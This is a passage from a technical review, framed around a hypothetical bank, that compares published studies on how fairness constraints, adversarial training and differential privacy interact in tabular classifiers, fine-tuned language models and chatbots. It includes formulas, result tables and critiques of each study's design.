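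Noise on the group label protects only that label. The bank would still train on each customer's real income and repayment history, so the classifier could still memorise the few defaulters in group B. To limit membership inference too, the bank would need a method that covers the whole record, such as DP-SGD.

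## Training for fairness and robustness together

To get a classifier that treats men and women alike and withstands altered applications, the bank can add a fairness penalty, or a limit on the gap between groups, to adversarial training. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, call the conflict between these goals unavoidable. Rivas and Frank nevertheless trained classifiers on the Adult dataset that were both fairer than ordinary ones and more accurate under attack. The two teams equalised different things, and their data probably pushed the decision boundary in opposite directions.

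### How equal error rates can increase vulnerability

Fairness for Tran and colleagues means closing the accuracy gap, so that every group has the same error rate. Their theory treats the two output classes as the groups. As in the two-cloud example of Xu and colleagues, one class is compact and the other is spread out, but here each point is a single number. The compact class is centred at −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the spread-out class is centred at 1 with a standard deviation of K. The classifier assigns everything above a threshold to the spread-out class. The thresholds that minimise average error, equalise the two error rates, and minimise error under an attack of size ε are

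ordinary: −1 − 2/(K² − 1) + K/(K² − 1) × √(2(K² − 1) ln K + 4)

fair: −1 + 2/(K + 1)

robust: −1 − (2 − (K² + 1)ε)/(K² − 1) + K/(K² − 1) × √(2(K² − 1) ln K + (2 − 2ε)²)

With K = 5 and ε = 0.1, these formulas give the following results:

| Classifier | Threshold | Error, compact class (%) | Error, spread-out class (%) | Average error (%) | Average error under attack (%) | Average distance to threshold |
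|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 3.6 | 48.4 | 26.0 | 26.8 | 2.9 |
| Fair | −0.67 | 36.9 | 36.9 | 36.9 | 39.2 | 2.5 |
| Robust | 0.89 | 2.9 | 49.2 | 26.0 | 26.8 | 3.0 |

The ordinary threshold is in the tail of the compact class, where there are few points. Equal error rates require a threshold near the middle of that class, where a small perturbation moves many points across it. The attack therefore adds 2.3 percentage points of error to the fair classifier and only 0.8 to the ordinary one. Adversarial training moves the threshold away from the middle of the compact class. Tran and colleagues prove that the fair, ordinary and robust thresholds always come in that order, provided that K and ε aren't too large. They also prove that no threshold between the two centres has a smaller average distance to the points than the fair one. A larger fairness penalty moves the threshold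 further towards the compact class, until the error rates are equal.

This fits the evidence on output classes. Adversarial training widens the accuracy gaps between classes, and *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness* reports that a larger perturbation radius widens the gap in robust accuracy further. A penalty that closes those gaps would conflict with adversarial training.

However, the example mostly shows a loss of accuracy. Under attack, the fair classifier's error is 12.4 points higher than the ordinary one's, but 10.9 of those points remain without any attack. The robust classifier hardly improves on the ordinary one. The fair classifier also does so badly because it uses only one number, so it can't help the spread-out class without harming the compact one. A bank with dozens of facts about each applicant may have better options.

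### Experiments on images

Tran and colleagues then trained three neural network designs on three image datasets. UTKFace has more than 20,000 small photographs of faces, which the networks sorted into either five ethnic categories or nine age bands. In the other two, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, the groups were again the output classes. The fairness penalty was a weight, λ, times the sum of the differences between each group's loss and the overall loss.

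As λ rose from 0 to 2, the differences between groups generally shrank, but the networks made more errors on clean images and became easier to fool. On the ethnicity task, the fair networks had up to 9% more boundary errors (those that appear only under attack). The pattern was similar with a stronger attack and with a different fairness method, which puts extra weight on groups with a high loss.

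Tran and colleagues also report that images moved closer to the decision boundary. They couldn't measure this distance directly in a neural network, so they used the difference between the network's two highest class probabilities. The attacks are better evidence, because this difference measures confidence, and a network can have low confidence in its prediction for an image that no small change would affect.

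None of these networks had adversarial training. In a further experiment on the ethnicity task, Tran and colleagues minimised

(average loss on altered images) + λ × |a group's average clean loss − overall average clean loss|

A larger λ reduced the distance measure, while a larger perturbation size increased it but caused more errors on clean images. At every λ tested, more adversarial training reduced errors under attack. So the fairness penalty didn't stop adversarial training from working, although it made the combination harder to get right.

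Their proposed remedy is to change the loss. Suppose the classifier gives an example a score of −4 when the correct answer is positive. The usual log loss is then 4.0, compared with 1.3 for a score of −1. A few badly misclassified examples can therefore dominate a group's average loss, and the fairness penalty moves the boundary a long way to accommodate them. Tran and colleagues use the ramp loss instead:

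min(1, max(0, 1 − y × score))

where y is 1 or −1. Its value is 1 for both examples, so extreme mistakes count no more than mild ones. In most of their tests, the fair networks trained with this loss were fairer and more robust than those trained with the usual one. Some of the harm therefore came from the choice of loss. The thresholds in the table above count each mistake equally, though, so the ramp loss can't remove the conflict they describe. The ramp loss is also flat for every misclassified example, which means that training makes no direct effort to correct one. This could be a problem for a group that the classifier gets mostly wrong at first.

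### A parity limit inside adversarial training

Rivas and Frank measure fairness by the parity gap between men and women, and each of these groups contains both high and low earners. They solve

minimise: average loss on altered records, subject to q² ≤ τ

Here q is the gap between men's and women's average predicted probability of a high income, computed on the altered records. The limit τ is in squared units, so τ = 0.015 allows a gap of about 12 percentage points. After each pass through the data, the procedure puts more weight on closing the gap if it is above the limit and less if it is below. The final classifier is the one with the lowest loss under attack among those that met the limit on separate validation data. All 30 training runs produced at least one classifier that met the limit.

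They tested logistic regression and a small neural network with 64 hidden units, neither of which used sex as an input. Their main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on high earners and the accuracy on low earners. A classifier that predicts that everyone is a low earner scores 50%. The results below are averages over three runs, with τ = 0.015 and an attack of size 0.3. A positive gap favours men.

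| Model and training | Balanced accuracy, clean (%) | Parity gap, clean | Equal opportunity gap, clean | Balanced accuracy, attacked (%) | Parity gap, attacked | Equal opportunity gap, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ordinary | 76.5 | 19.0 | 12.2 | 64.1 | 23.9 | 14.0 |
| Logistic, adversarial | 74.0 | 18.5 | 17.3 | 71.9 | 19.2 | 16.1 |
| Logistic, adversarial with limit | 69.1 | 9.1 | −3.0 | 67.3 | 9.2 | −2.7 |
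| Network, ordinary | 78.3 | 18.6 | 8.0 | 62.8 | 24.2 | 6.4 |
| Network, adversarial | 77.5 | 18.3 | 8.7 | 74.2 | 18.9 | 9.9 |
| Network, adversarial with limit | 74.3 | 10.0 | −8.7 | 71.1 | 9.6 | −9.8 |

The attack widened the ordinary logistic model's parity gap by 4.9 points, because it turned many more men than women into predicted high earners. With adversarial training, the gap grew by only 0.7 points, or 86% less. For the network, it grew by 89.5% less. But adversarial training barely changed the parity gap on clean data, which fell from 19.0 to 18.5 points for logistic regression.

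Although the parity gap stayed almost constant, adversarial training alone widened the logistic model's equal opportunity gap on clean records from 12.2 to 17.3 points. The share of high-earning women whom the model recognised fell from 49% to 40%, while the share of high-earning men fell only from 62% to 58%. The network's equal opportunity gap hardly changed. Adversarial training also protected high-earning men more than high-earning women. Under attack, it raised the logistic model's recognition of these men by 5.7 points and of these women by 3.6 points. In the network, the gains were 9.0 and 5.6 points. These results are direct evidence about groups of people, which the experiments on image classes couldn't provide.

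Adding the limit halved the parity gap. Under attack, it lowered balanced accuracy by 4.6 points for logistic regression and 3.1 points for the network, compared with adversarial training alone. Both models still scored higher under attack than with ordinary training, by 3.2 and 8.3 points, but they scored lower on clean records, by 7.3 and 4.0 points. The bank would gain accuracy from the combination only if attacks like these were common enough.

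The robustness figures for logistic regression are unusually trustworthy. In a linear model, the most damaging change moves each field as far as the limit allows in the direction given by its weight. A one-step attack can do this, and on the ordinary model it gave the same results as projected gradient descent.

Rivas and Frank also tried a shortcut in which they altered the training records once, against an ordinary model, and never updated them. The resulting network had a balanced accuracy of 79% on clean records and 4% under attack, far worse than with no defence. A bank that took this shortcut might wrongly conclude that adversarial training doesn't work on its data.

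### The price of a tighter limit

These are the results under attack at all five limits:

| Limit τ | Logistic, balanced accuracy (%) | Logistic, parity gap | Logistic, equal opportunity gap | Network, balanced accuracy (%) | Network, parity gap | Network, equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 70.67 | 15.4 | 9.8 | 73.07 | 14.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.020 | 69.19 | 11.9 | 3.0 | 72.11 | 12.2 | −3.3 |
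| 0.015 | 67.30 | 9.2 | −2.7 | 71.09 | 9.6 | −9.8 |
| 0.010 | 65.33 | 6.3 | −8.1 | 69.89 | 7.3 | −14.3 |
| 0.005 | 58.98 | 0.3 | −19.9 | 66.95 | 2.9 | −22.5 |

Balanced accuracy falls faster as the parity gap closes. Compared with adversarial training alone, the loosest fairness limit cut the logistic model's parity gap by 3.8 points and lowered its balanced accuracy by 1.2 points. The last step, tightening the limit from 0.010 to 0.005, cut the gap by a further 6.0 points and lowered balanced accuracy by another 6.4. At the tightest limit, logistic regression did worse under attack than it did with ordinary training, while the network still did better.

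The loss of balanced accuracy may be partly an artefact of how the classifiers turn probabilities into decisions. Rivas and Frank also report AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks people. Between adversarial training alone and the tightest limit, the logistic model's AUC under attack fell only from 85.7% to 84.0%, while its balanced accuracy fell by 13 points. The model still ranked people almost as well, but it gave far fewer of them a probability above 50%, the fixed cut-off for a "yes". A lower cut-off might recover some of the balanced accuracy, but it would also change the parity gap, so someone would have to test whether the trade-off is any better.

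### Why the equal opportunity gap reverses

At the tighter limits, high-earning women have a better chance of a correct "yes" than high-earning men. An identity that Rivas and Frank prove explains how a smaller parity gap can go with a reversed equal opportunity gap. Let π be the share of a group that is truly positive, TPR the rate of positive predictions among those people, and FPR the rate among everyone else in the group. A group's overall rate of positive predictions is π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR. Subtracting the rate for group B from the rate for group A and rearranging gives

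parity gap = π_A × (TPR_A − TPR_B) + (1 − π_A) × (FPR_A − FPR_B) + (π_A − π_B) × (TPR_B − FPR_B)

The first term contains the equal opportunity gap, and the second contains the gap in false positives. The third comes from the difference between the groups in how many people are truly positive. In the bank's sample of twenty, the three terms are 20.0, 3.3 and 6.7 points, which add up to the parity gap of 30.

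In Adult, the published rates imply that about 31% of men and 11% of women are high earners. For logistic regression on clean records, the terms are:

| Training | Equal opportunity term | False-positive term | Term for unequal incomes | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 5.4 | 5.4 | 7.6 | 18.5 |
| Adversarial with limit (τ = 0.015) | −0.9 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 9.1 |

The limit did not reduce the third term, which grew slightly because the classifier became better at telling high-earning women from low-earning ones. If that term stays at 8.4 points, the other two must add up to −8.4 for the parity gap to be zero. With equal false-positive rates, the equal opportunity gap would have to be about −27 points. The bank could avoid such a large reversal by wrongly approving more women than men, or by getting worse at telling which women earn more, but neither is attractive.

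The reversal is therefore mostly a conflict between two definitions of fairness, caused by unequal incomes in the data. Even a perfect classifier would have a parity gap of about 20 points on this data. Robustness isn't a term in the identity, so a classifier trained for parity alone could show the same reversal.

At τ = 0.015, about 90% of the improvement in parity came from giving men fewer positive predictions. The share of men with a positive prediction fell by 8.4 points, while the share of women rose by only 1.0. Among high earners, the share correctly identified fell by 15.8 points for men and rose by 4.5 points for women, which reversed the equal opportunity gap from 17.3 points to −3.0. Rivas and Frank call this levelling down and warn against treating a smaller gap as an improvement in itself.

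The limit at which the reversal happens is uncertain. At τ = 0.015, the logistic model's equal opportunity gap under attack was −6.5, +3.1 and −4.8 points in the three runs. The three runs show the general trend, but the bank couldn't use them to find a limit that makes both gaps small.

### What the missing comparisons leave open

Rivas and Frank acknowledge that they never trained a model with the parity limit alone, which is the most important gap in the design. Without that fourth model, nobody can tell whether enforcing parity lowers accuracy more when combined with adversarial training. A fair model without adversarial training might lose just as much balanced accuracy on clean records, in which case the two methods wouldn't conflict. Comparing its resistance to attacks with the ordinary model's would also directly test the claim of Tran and colleagues.

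The results also come from one dataset and one protected attribute. The training attack reached only a third of its stated size, so a stronger one might change both the benefits and the drawbacks. Rivas and Frank didn't measure privacy. Logistic regression with 102 inputs and 27,132 training records has little capacity to memorise individuals, but a larger model might memorise the few high-earning women to meet the limit.

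### Attacks on fairness itself

An attacker might also want to make the classifier unfair. *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy* (Chai, Jang and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who alter records to widen the gap between groups. In an earlier version of this work, *To be Robust and to be Fair* (Chai and Wang, 2023), a perturbation of size 0.1 on CelebA widened the gap in true-positive rates between younger and older people from 3 points to 86.

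To widen the bank's parity gap, an attacker would push every score in group A up and every score in group B down. An attacker who just wants mistakes would push repayers down and defaulters up:

| | To cause mistakes | To widen the parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, repays | Down | Up |
| Group A, defaults | Up | Up |
| Group B, repays | Down | Down |
| Group B, defaults | Up | Down |

The two attacks push in the same direction for A's defaulters and B's repayers, so ordinary adversarial training directly protects these people's scores against both. The argument is less direct for A's repayers and B's defaulters. If a small change to a person's record can barely lower their score, the score is probably fairly flat around that record, so a small change can barely raise it either. Chai and Wang compare such a person with a similar one in the other group whom adversarial training does protect,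 and prove an upper limit on how differently the two can respond to an attack on fairness. The limit gets looser as the two records get further apart, so it guarantees little for someone with no close counterpart in the other group. The proof also relies on approximating the classifier by a straight line at each step.

Their method trains on records altered to cause mistakes and adds one of three standard fairness methods. This table shows the version with a fairness penalty during training, with the parity gaps in percentage points:

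| Dataset | Perturbation size in training | Gap, no attack | Gap, attack of size 0.1 | Gap, attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.2 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| COMPAS | 0.005 | 13.3 | 57.2 | 85.5 |
| German credit | 0.01 | 12.0 | 17.0 | 67.0 |
| CelebA | 0.1 | 7.0 | 11.4 | 45.0 |

Chai and Wang report that the gaps grew much faster without adversarial training, even in models with a fairness method. But the table also shows that the protection can be limited. They used the largest perturbation size at which training still converged, which was tiny for COMPAS and German credit, and much larger attacks could still open a wide gap.

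The excellent result on Adult is somewhat suspect. The protected attribute there was race, and the classifier recognised only about a quarter of high earners in either group, so it had few positive predictions to distribute unequally. The attack should also have raised white people's scores, but the classifier's recognition rate for white high earners fell from 28% to 20%. The attack may have failed to find the most damaging changes.

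Chai and Wang trained a network against attacks on fairness, using records altered to widen the parity gap. The network also kept more of its accuracy under an ordinary attack than one without this training. This supports Chai and colleagues' claim that robust fairness and robust accuracy help each other. It doesn't contradict Tran and colleagues, who asked whether closing the gap on unaltered data makes a classifier easier to fool.

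### How often fairness methods reduce robustness

In *Causality-Aided Trade-off Analysis for Machine Learning Fairness*, Ji, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested 12 fairness methods with a small neural network on the Adult, COMPAS and German credit datasets. They counted a trade-off when a method improved one measure and worsened another. To look for the reasons, they used a causal graph, a map of which measures influence which.

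Their published counts don't support their conclusion that trade-offs between fairness and robustness are inevitable. They give these counts only for the German credit dataset, which has 1,000 records. For each pairing of a group fairness measure with an adversarial attack in their table, between 0 and 4 of the 12 methods produced a trade-off. Even without the three methods that only adjust finished predictions, which are hard to attack in the usual way, 4 out of 9 would still be a minority. The counts also include methods that improved robustness and worsened fairness. Fairness methods that leave robustness intact seem fairly common on this dataset.

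The causal explanations also don't generalize well. Ji and colleagues built six graphs, one for each combination of dataset and protected attribute, with an average of 138 links each. Only 14 links appeared in all six. In the German credit results, the network's width and training accuracy often appear among the causes. This suggests that a fairness method affects robustness partly by changing how closely the network fits its training data, which the bank can control in other ways. Their robustness measures also include membership inference, which this report treats as a privacy issue, so their general conclusion mixes robustness with privacy.

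### Why the two verdicts differ

Tran and colleagues find that fair networks are easier to fool than ordinary ones. Rivas and Frank add fairness to adversarial training and find that the resulting model still performs better under attack than an ordinary one. These findings are compatible because adversarial training can add more robustness than the fairness constraint removes. The joint experiment by Tran and colleagues also showed that adversarial training works alongside a fairness penalty.

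Researchers still disagree about whether fairness makes a classifier more sensitive to attack. In Rivas and Frank's experiment, the attack lowered the adversarially trained logistic model's balanced accuracy by 2.1 points without the fairness limit and 1.8 points with it. It lowered the network's by 3.3 points without the limit and 3.2 points with it. The limit lowered accuracy with and without an attack, but it didn't make the attack more damaging.

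Tran and colleagues' distance argument can probably explain this. In their example, equal error rates require a threshold where many data points lie. Most people in Adult are low earners, and the classifier mostly predicts "no" for them. Rivas and Frank's limit closed the gap mainly by giving men fewer positive predictions, which would move the boundary away from most low-earning men and leave fewer of them close enough for an attack to change their predictions.

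The results for each sex offer some support for this explanation. With the limit, the share of correct predictions that the attack overturned in the logistic model fell from 3.3% to 2.4% for men, who received fewer positive predictions than before. For women, who received slightly more, it rose from 0.7% to 1.1%. But there was no such rise for women under weaker attacks or in the neural network, and Rivas and Frank didn't measure distances to the boundary, so the explanation needs a proper test.

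If it is right, the bank's vulnerability would depend on how the bank closes the gap. Approving fewer people in group A would move the boundary away from most of that group's declined applicants. If the bank instead approved more people in group B, as its lawyers might well prefer, the boundary would move towards group B's declined applicants, who could then more easily get approved by misstating a few numbers.

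## Fine-tuned language models

The bank may also want to classify text, for example to find customers' letters that need an urgent reply. It would probably start with a pretrained language model, which someone else has trained on a huge amount of text to predict missing or upcoming words. The bank would then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on its own labelled letters. At this stage it can add a fairness penalty, train on altered letters or use DP-SGD.

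Far fewer researchers have measured side effects in language models than in image or tabular classifiers. Some of the best-known results come from text generators and chatbots, for which fairness and privacy can mean something different than they do for classifiers.

### One regulariser at a time

Pawelczyk and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models, a family of language models in many sizes, for fairness, privacy and two kinds of robustness. They wanted to know whether a small model can pass such properties on to a larger one, which could be useful when nobody can supply correct labels for the larger model. Their weak-to-strong set-up has three steps:

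1. Fine-tune a small model (14 million parameters) on correct labels.
2. Use it to label a second set of examples.
3. Fine-tune a large model (410 million parameters) on those labels.

They compared using a regulariser at neither stage of fine-tuning, only on the small model, or on both models.

For adversarial robustness, they used AdvGLUE++, which contains sentences for six language tasks and versions of those sentences altered by typos or substituted words. Training on a mix of original and altered sentences raised the small model's robust accuracy from 71% to 78%. The large model was more robust than the small one when both or neither had trained on altered sentences, but not when only the small one had. For robustness to changes in style, they added random noise during training to the numbers that represent each word, then tested the models on sentences rewritten in other styles, such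 as Shakespeare's. When only the small model was trained with noise, it was 72% accurate on these sentences and the large model was 75% accurate.

The privacy test used 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron. Pawelczyk and colleagues gave each model the start of an email and measured how much of the real continuation it reproduced, which they call the extraction rate. DP-SGD lowered the small model's rate from 18% to 14%. When only the small model was trained with DP-SGD, the large model's rate fell from 45% to 44%, because the large model trained on different emails. When both models were trained with DP-SGD, the large model's rate fell to 26%.

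Even the 26% figure may count text that the model learned before fine-tuning. *Decomposed Trust* notes that the Enron emails are widely used to train language models, and Pythia's pretraining data include them. Using DP-SGD during fine-tuning can't protect emails that the model has already memorised.

Fairness and adversarial robustness each lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points, a figure that doesn't cover privacy. For fairness, the models classified people in the Adult dataset. Their parity gap fell by up to 3 points, which Pawelczyk and colleagues equate to a 60% reduction. That implies an initial gap of only about 5 points, compared with 19 for Rivas and Frank's ordinary classifiers on a different version of the data.

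The robustness result of 78% may also be well above what these models would score against an attacker who targeted them directly. The altered sentences were ready-made, and the training and test sentences came from the same collection. After training on a fixed set of altered records, Rivas and Frank's network did very badly against a new attack.

The bank can learn from this preprint roughly how much fairness and robustness reduce accuracy, but not how they affect each other or privacy. Each property had its own dataset and regulariser, and the privacy test involved generating text instead of classifying it. Nobody attacked the fair income classifiers with altered records or tried to infer who was in their training data. The abstract of the version that Pawelczyk and colleagues published in 2026 reports the same overall results and mentions no side effects or combined regularisers. Cresswell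 argues that studying properties separately misses how they interact.

### Group gaps after private fine-tuning

The most useful experiment for the bank is by Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation*. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify blog posts as being about technology or the arts, and product reviews as favourable or unfavourable. They divided the writers into four groups by gender and age, and measured the gap between the groups on which the classifier performed best and worst.

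They trained with and without DP-SGD, and with and without a fairness method called group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO. Instead of the average loss over all examples, Group DRO minimises

maximum over groups g of (average loss in group g)

so it always works on whichever group currently has the highest loss. This design gives all four models needed to test for a conflict. Performance here is the F1 score, which combines the share of positives that a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. The private models have an ε of about 1:

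| | Neither | Group DRO | DP-SGD | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs, F1 (%) | 69.9 | 69.2 | 64.8 | 63.0 |
| Blogs, gap between groups (points) | 10.8 | 7.8 | 13.6 | 7.7 |
| UK reviews, F1 (%) | 93.3 | 93.1 | 88.9 | 82.0 |
| US reviews, F1 (%) | 89.4 | 89.9 | 66.6 | 34.2 |

DP-SGD alone widened the gap by 2.8 points on blogs and from 1.8 to 3.7 points on UK reviews. Private training therefore seems to harm some groups more than others in text classifiers too, even after pretraining, although the gap on UK reviews is still small.

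Hansen and colleagues report that, with Group DRO, privacy made the classifiers fairer on four of their five datasets. One of the four is the blog dataset, where the gap went from 7.8 to 7.7 points, a negligible change given that the private figure varied by about 2.7 points between runs. The gap fell much further on celebrity photographs, from 51 points to 6, while accuracy fell from 95% to 87%. They describe the improvements on text as small.

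The combination also lowered performance by more than the two methods did separately. On UK reviews, Group DRO alone lowered F1 by 0.2 points and DP-SGD alone by 4.4, but together they lowered it by 11.3. The US classifier had almost stopped working, so a small gap between its groups would have little value. The combination is more attractive on blogs, where it reversed the widening of the gap caused by private training and lowered F1 by only another 1.8 points.

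Hansen and colleagues think that privacy helps Group DRO by stopping the model from fitting its training data too closely. A large network can fit nearly every training example, which leaves little loss in any group for Group DRO to reduce. Earlier research had found that Group DRO needs strong regularisation, and the noise in DP-SGD has an effect somewhat like that of standard regularisers. This explanation is plausible, but they gave their non-private models very little regularisation. A non-private model with more regularisation might have been just as fair and more accurate, in which case privacy would have no fairness advantage over ordinary regularisation.

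### How the measure changes the verdict

Islam, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?*, fine-tuned BERT, a larger relative of DistilBERT, to detect abusive comments. They trained the last three layers (about 7% of the parameters) on two datasets and tried five levels of privacy. They defined groups by whom a comment mentions, such as women or Black people, rather than by who wrote it. A bank would need to decide which of these two definitions it cares about, since a classifier could treat all writers alike and still misjudge letters about a particular group.

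| | No privacy | ε = 9 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw, AUC (%) | 94.6 | 92.0 | 87.2 |
| Jigsaw, toxic comments caught (%) | 80.9 | 76.8 | 64.2 |
| UC Berkeley, AUC (%) | 85.5 | 81.3 | 79.0 |
| UC Berkeley, hate speech caught (%) | 62.3 | 46.9 | 37.1 |

On the UC Berkeley data, strict privacy reduced the equalised-odds gap, which fell from 9.0 points to 3.8 for comments about transgender people. Islam and colleagues attribute such improvements to the classifier catching less abuse overall. For example, suppose a classifier catches 60% of the hate speech about one group and 50% about another. If it then catches only half as much for each group, the gap falls from 10 points to 5, although both groups are worse off.

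On Jigsaw, the equalised-odds gap for comments about men, women, transgender people and white people was widest at an ε of 6 or 9 and narrowest at 0.5. Weak privacy widened these gaps compared with no privacy, while much stricter privacy narrowed them, so someone who tested only one private model could have found either effect.

The parity gap moved in opposite directions on the two datasets. For comments about men, it rose from 12.8 to 14.8 points on Jigsaw (at ε = 1) and fell from 23.7 to 13.2 on the UC Berkeley data (at ε = 0.5). Strict privacy lowered overall accuracy on Jigsaw from 91% to 87%, but raised it on comments about transgender people from 67% to 78%. The test set had only 129 such comments, so that figure is rough.

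Islam and colleagues nevertheless conclude that private training can increase bias, because several AUC scores for particular groups got worse. One of these scores is the chance that the classifier rates a toxic comment about other people as more toxic than a harmless comment about the group. A low score means that the classifier tends to give harmless mentions of the group high toxicity ratings, which is a serious problem for a moderation system. But the overall AUC fell too, and the group scores measure performance for each group rather than differences between groups, so they would fall even if the classifier got worse by the same amount for everyone.

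The training settings probably account for some of the harm. Islam and colleagues used batches of 64 comments and the same initial learning rate at every privacy level. The pretrained image models that did well under DP-SGD used batches thousands of times larger. Nobody in these studies trained a text classifier with comparable settings and measured the gaps between groups.

### Stereotypes in private text generators

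Text written by a language model may have no correct label, so researchers often measure the model's preference for stereotypes instead. *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) found more gender bias after private fine-tuning than after ordinary fine-tuning. It also reports that the gradients for text about women and text about men shrank at different rates during training, which suggests that the model was learning unevenly from the two.

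In *Trade-Offs Between Fairness and Privacy in Language Modeling*, Matzken, Eger and Habernal (2023) found almost no effect. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, on a sample of unpublished novels. One of their fairness methods adds a copy of each passage with the gendered words swapped, such as "he" for "she". They then compared the model's probabilities for sentences such as "This man is a carpenter" and "This woman is a carpenter". A score of 50% means the model gives the male version the higher probability half the time.

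| | Preference for male version (%) | Members found by attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before fine-tuning | 43.7 | Not tested |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.1 | 6.0 |
| Gender swapping | 55.1 | 7.6 |
| DP-SGD | 43.6 | 5.7 |
| Gender swapping and DP-SGD | 43.7 | 2.9 |

All the private models scored almost exactly the same as GPT-2 did before fine-tuning. The simplest explanation is that private fine-tuning hardly changed the model, at least in this respect. Matzken and colleagues trained only about 0.4 million additional parameters, with a low learning rate, and the privacy noise may have hidden most of what the model could have learned. If so, the bank can't use this experiment to predict whether a private model that does learn its task will also learn stereotypes.

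They also conclude that gender swapping increases leakage on its own but reduces it when combined with DP-SGD. The attack is too weak to support this. They set its threshold to allow a false-positive rate of up to 10%. Random guessing at that rate would find 10% of the members, more than the attack found in any model. The differences in the last column might come from details of the attack, which handles the gender-swapped models differently from the others.

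In a newer study, *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026) looked at privacy during pretraining instead of fine-tuning. They tested VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter Google model, which they believe is the only publicly available large language model pretrained with DP-SGD. Its ε of 2 gives the pretraining data some protection, which private fine-tuning does not.

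Tenorio and colleagues compared VaultGemma with two non-private Gemma models. One test uses pairs of sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as "she" or "he" for a nurse. VaultGemma favored the stereotypical version 50% of the time, compared with 59% for the non-private model of the same size and 62% for a larger one. VaultGemma also favored stereotypes less on most other tests of this kind, but it had no consistent advantage when the models wrote freely.

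On the Adult dataset, the three models predicted incomes from a few examples in the prompt. With four examples balanced by race and income, VaultGemma had a parity gap of 3 points, compared with 8 for the non-private model of the same size. But VaultGemma's accuracy was 54%, compared with 66% for the other model and 50% for guessing. A model that guesses will have a small gap between any two groups, so VaultGemma's smaller gap isn't evidence that private pretraining is fairer.

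The stereotype results are more convincing, but they also lack a proper control. The non-private model of the same size is from a later generation of Gemma, and the one from VaultGemma's own generation is twice as large. Comparing VaultGemma with a non-private copy trained on the same data would show how much of the difference comes from DP-SGD.

### Synonyms and gendered words

Robustness training may help fairness in text classifiers, because both can involve ignoring irrelevant words. A classifier that labels a letter urgent should still do so if someone changes "problem" to "difficulty" or "he" to "she". Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues tested this idea in *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?* (2021), using BERT and SAFER, a method that trains the model on sentences with some words replaced by randomly chosen substitutes. SAFER can then certify some predictions by proving that no permitted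 combination of substitutions would change them.

In their main test of equal opportunity, BERT had to work out people's occupations from their biographies. The gap is the difference between men and women in the rate of correct answers:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Gender gap (points) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.6 | 14.8 | 16.4 |
| Similar words | 74.4 | 13.4 | 72.6 |
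| Similar words and gendered pairs | 76.1 | 9.7 | 73.3 |

Training with similar words as substitutions greatly increased robustness but narrowed the gender gap by only 1.4 points. Adding pairs such as "he" and "she" to the permitted substitutions narrowed it by another 3.7 points and slightly improved the other two measures. This approach is promising for the bank because it pursues both goals with one training method. But most of the gain in fairness came from the gendered pairs, which are effectively a separate fairness method. Pruksachatkun and colleagues didn't train BERT with those pairs alone.

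On toxic comments, the fairness score adds up how far each group's error rates are from the overall rates. Training with similar words roughly halved it, from 0.553 to 0.286. Adding gendered pairs raised it to 0.347, perhaps because the pairs covered men and women but not the other groups in the test, such as gay and transgender people. The certified accuracies on this task, between 92% and 97%, are hard to interpret because only about 8% of the comments are toxic. A classifier that labeled every comment harmless would have a certified accuracy of 92%, since no substitution could change its answer.

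Pruksachatkun and colleagues also combined three fairness methods with robustness training in a smaller network that isn't a pretrained language model. They say that using both kinds of method improves both properties. On toxic comments, the combinations did improve on the fairness methods alone, but two of the three were less fair than robustness training alone. Robustness training alone reduced the unfairness score from 0.508 to 0.184. Adding word representations with less gender bias raised it to 0.459, and adding training against a second network that predicts the group raised it to 0.473. Adding the third method, which gives some examples more weight, lowered it to 0.165. On biographies, all three combinations had a smaller gap than robustness training alone.

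In the same experiment, the effect of fairness training alone on robustness depended on the method and the data, as it did for the tabular classifiers. On toxic comments, certified accuracy was 27% with ordinary training and 21%, 40% and 64% with the three fairness methods. On biographies, it was 12% with ordinary training and between 7% and 18% with the fairness methods.

### Chatbots that decline more requests

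For chatbots, Qian and colleagues found a conflict between privacy awareness and fairness awareness, which is the same measure for requests that invite discrimination. They report that fine-tuning chatbots on a few thousand examples to improve privacy awareness lowers fairness awareness. The table gives results for full fine-tuning, in which every parameter can change, and for their own remedy:

| Awareness (%) | Fairness: original | Fine-tuned | Remedy | Privacy: original | Fine-tuned | Remedy |
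|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 66.8 | 54.2 | 75.0 | 74.1 | 79.0 | 84.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.3 | 55.7 | 63.4 | 66.4 | 77.9 | 71.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | 55.0 | 40.5 | 57.8 | 37.6 | 53.0 | 44.1 |
| Llama2-7B | 73.9 | 54.8 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 67.6 | 84.3 |

Fine-tuning lowered fairness awareness in all four chatbots. In Llama2 it also lowered privacy awareness, so the result there can't be a trade-off between the two. Fine-tuning of any kind may weaken the careful behaviour that these chatbots learned earlier. *Decomposed Trust* found that fine-tuning on mathematics and programming could make models less robust and worse at moral judgements, which supports this suspicion. To show that privacy training in particular harms fairness awareness, researchers would need to compare it with an equal amount of fine-tuning on unrelated conversations.

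Qian and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of awareness rely on some of the same parts of the network, so that changing these parts for one disturbs the other. Their remedy, SPIN, removes the shared parts without any training:

1. Collect examples of requests and responses that concern fairness, and others that concern privacy.
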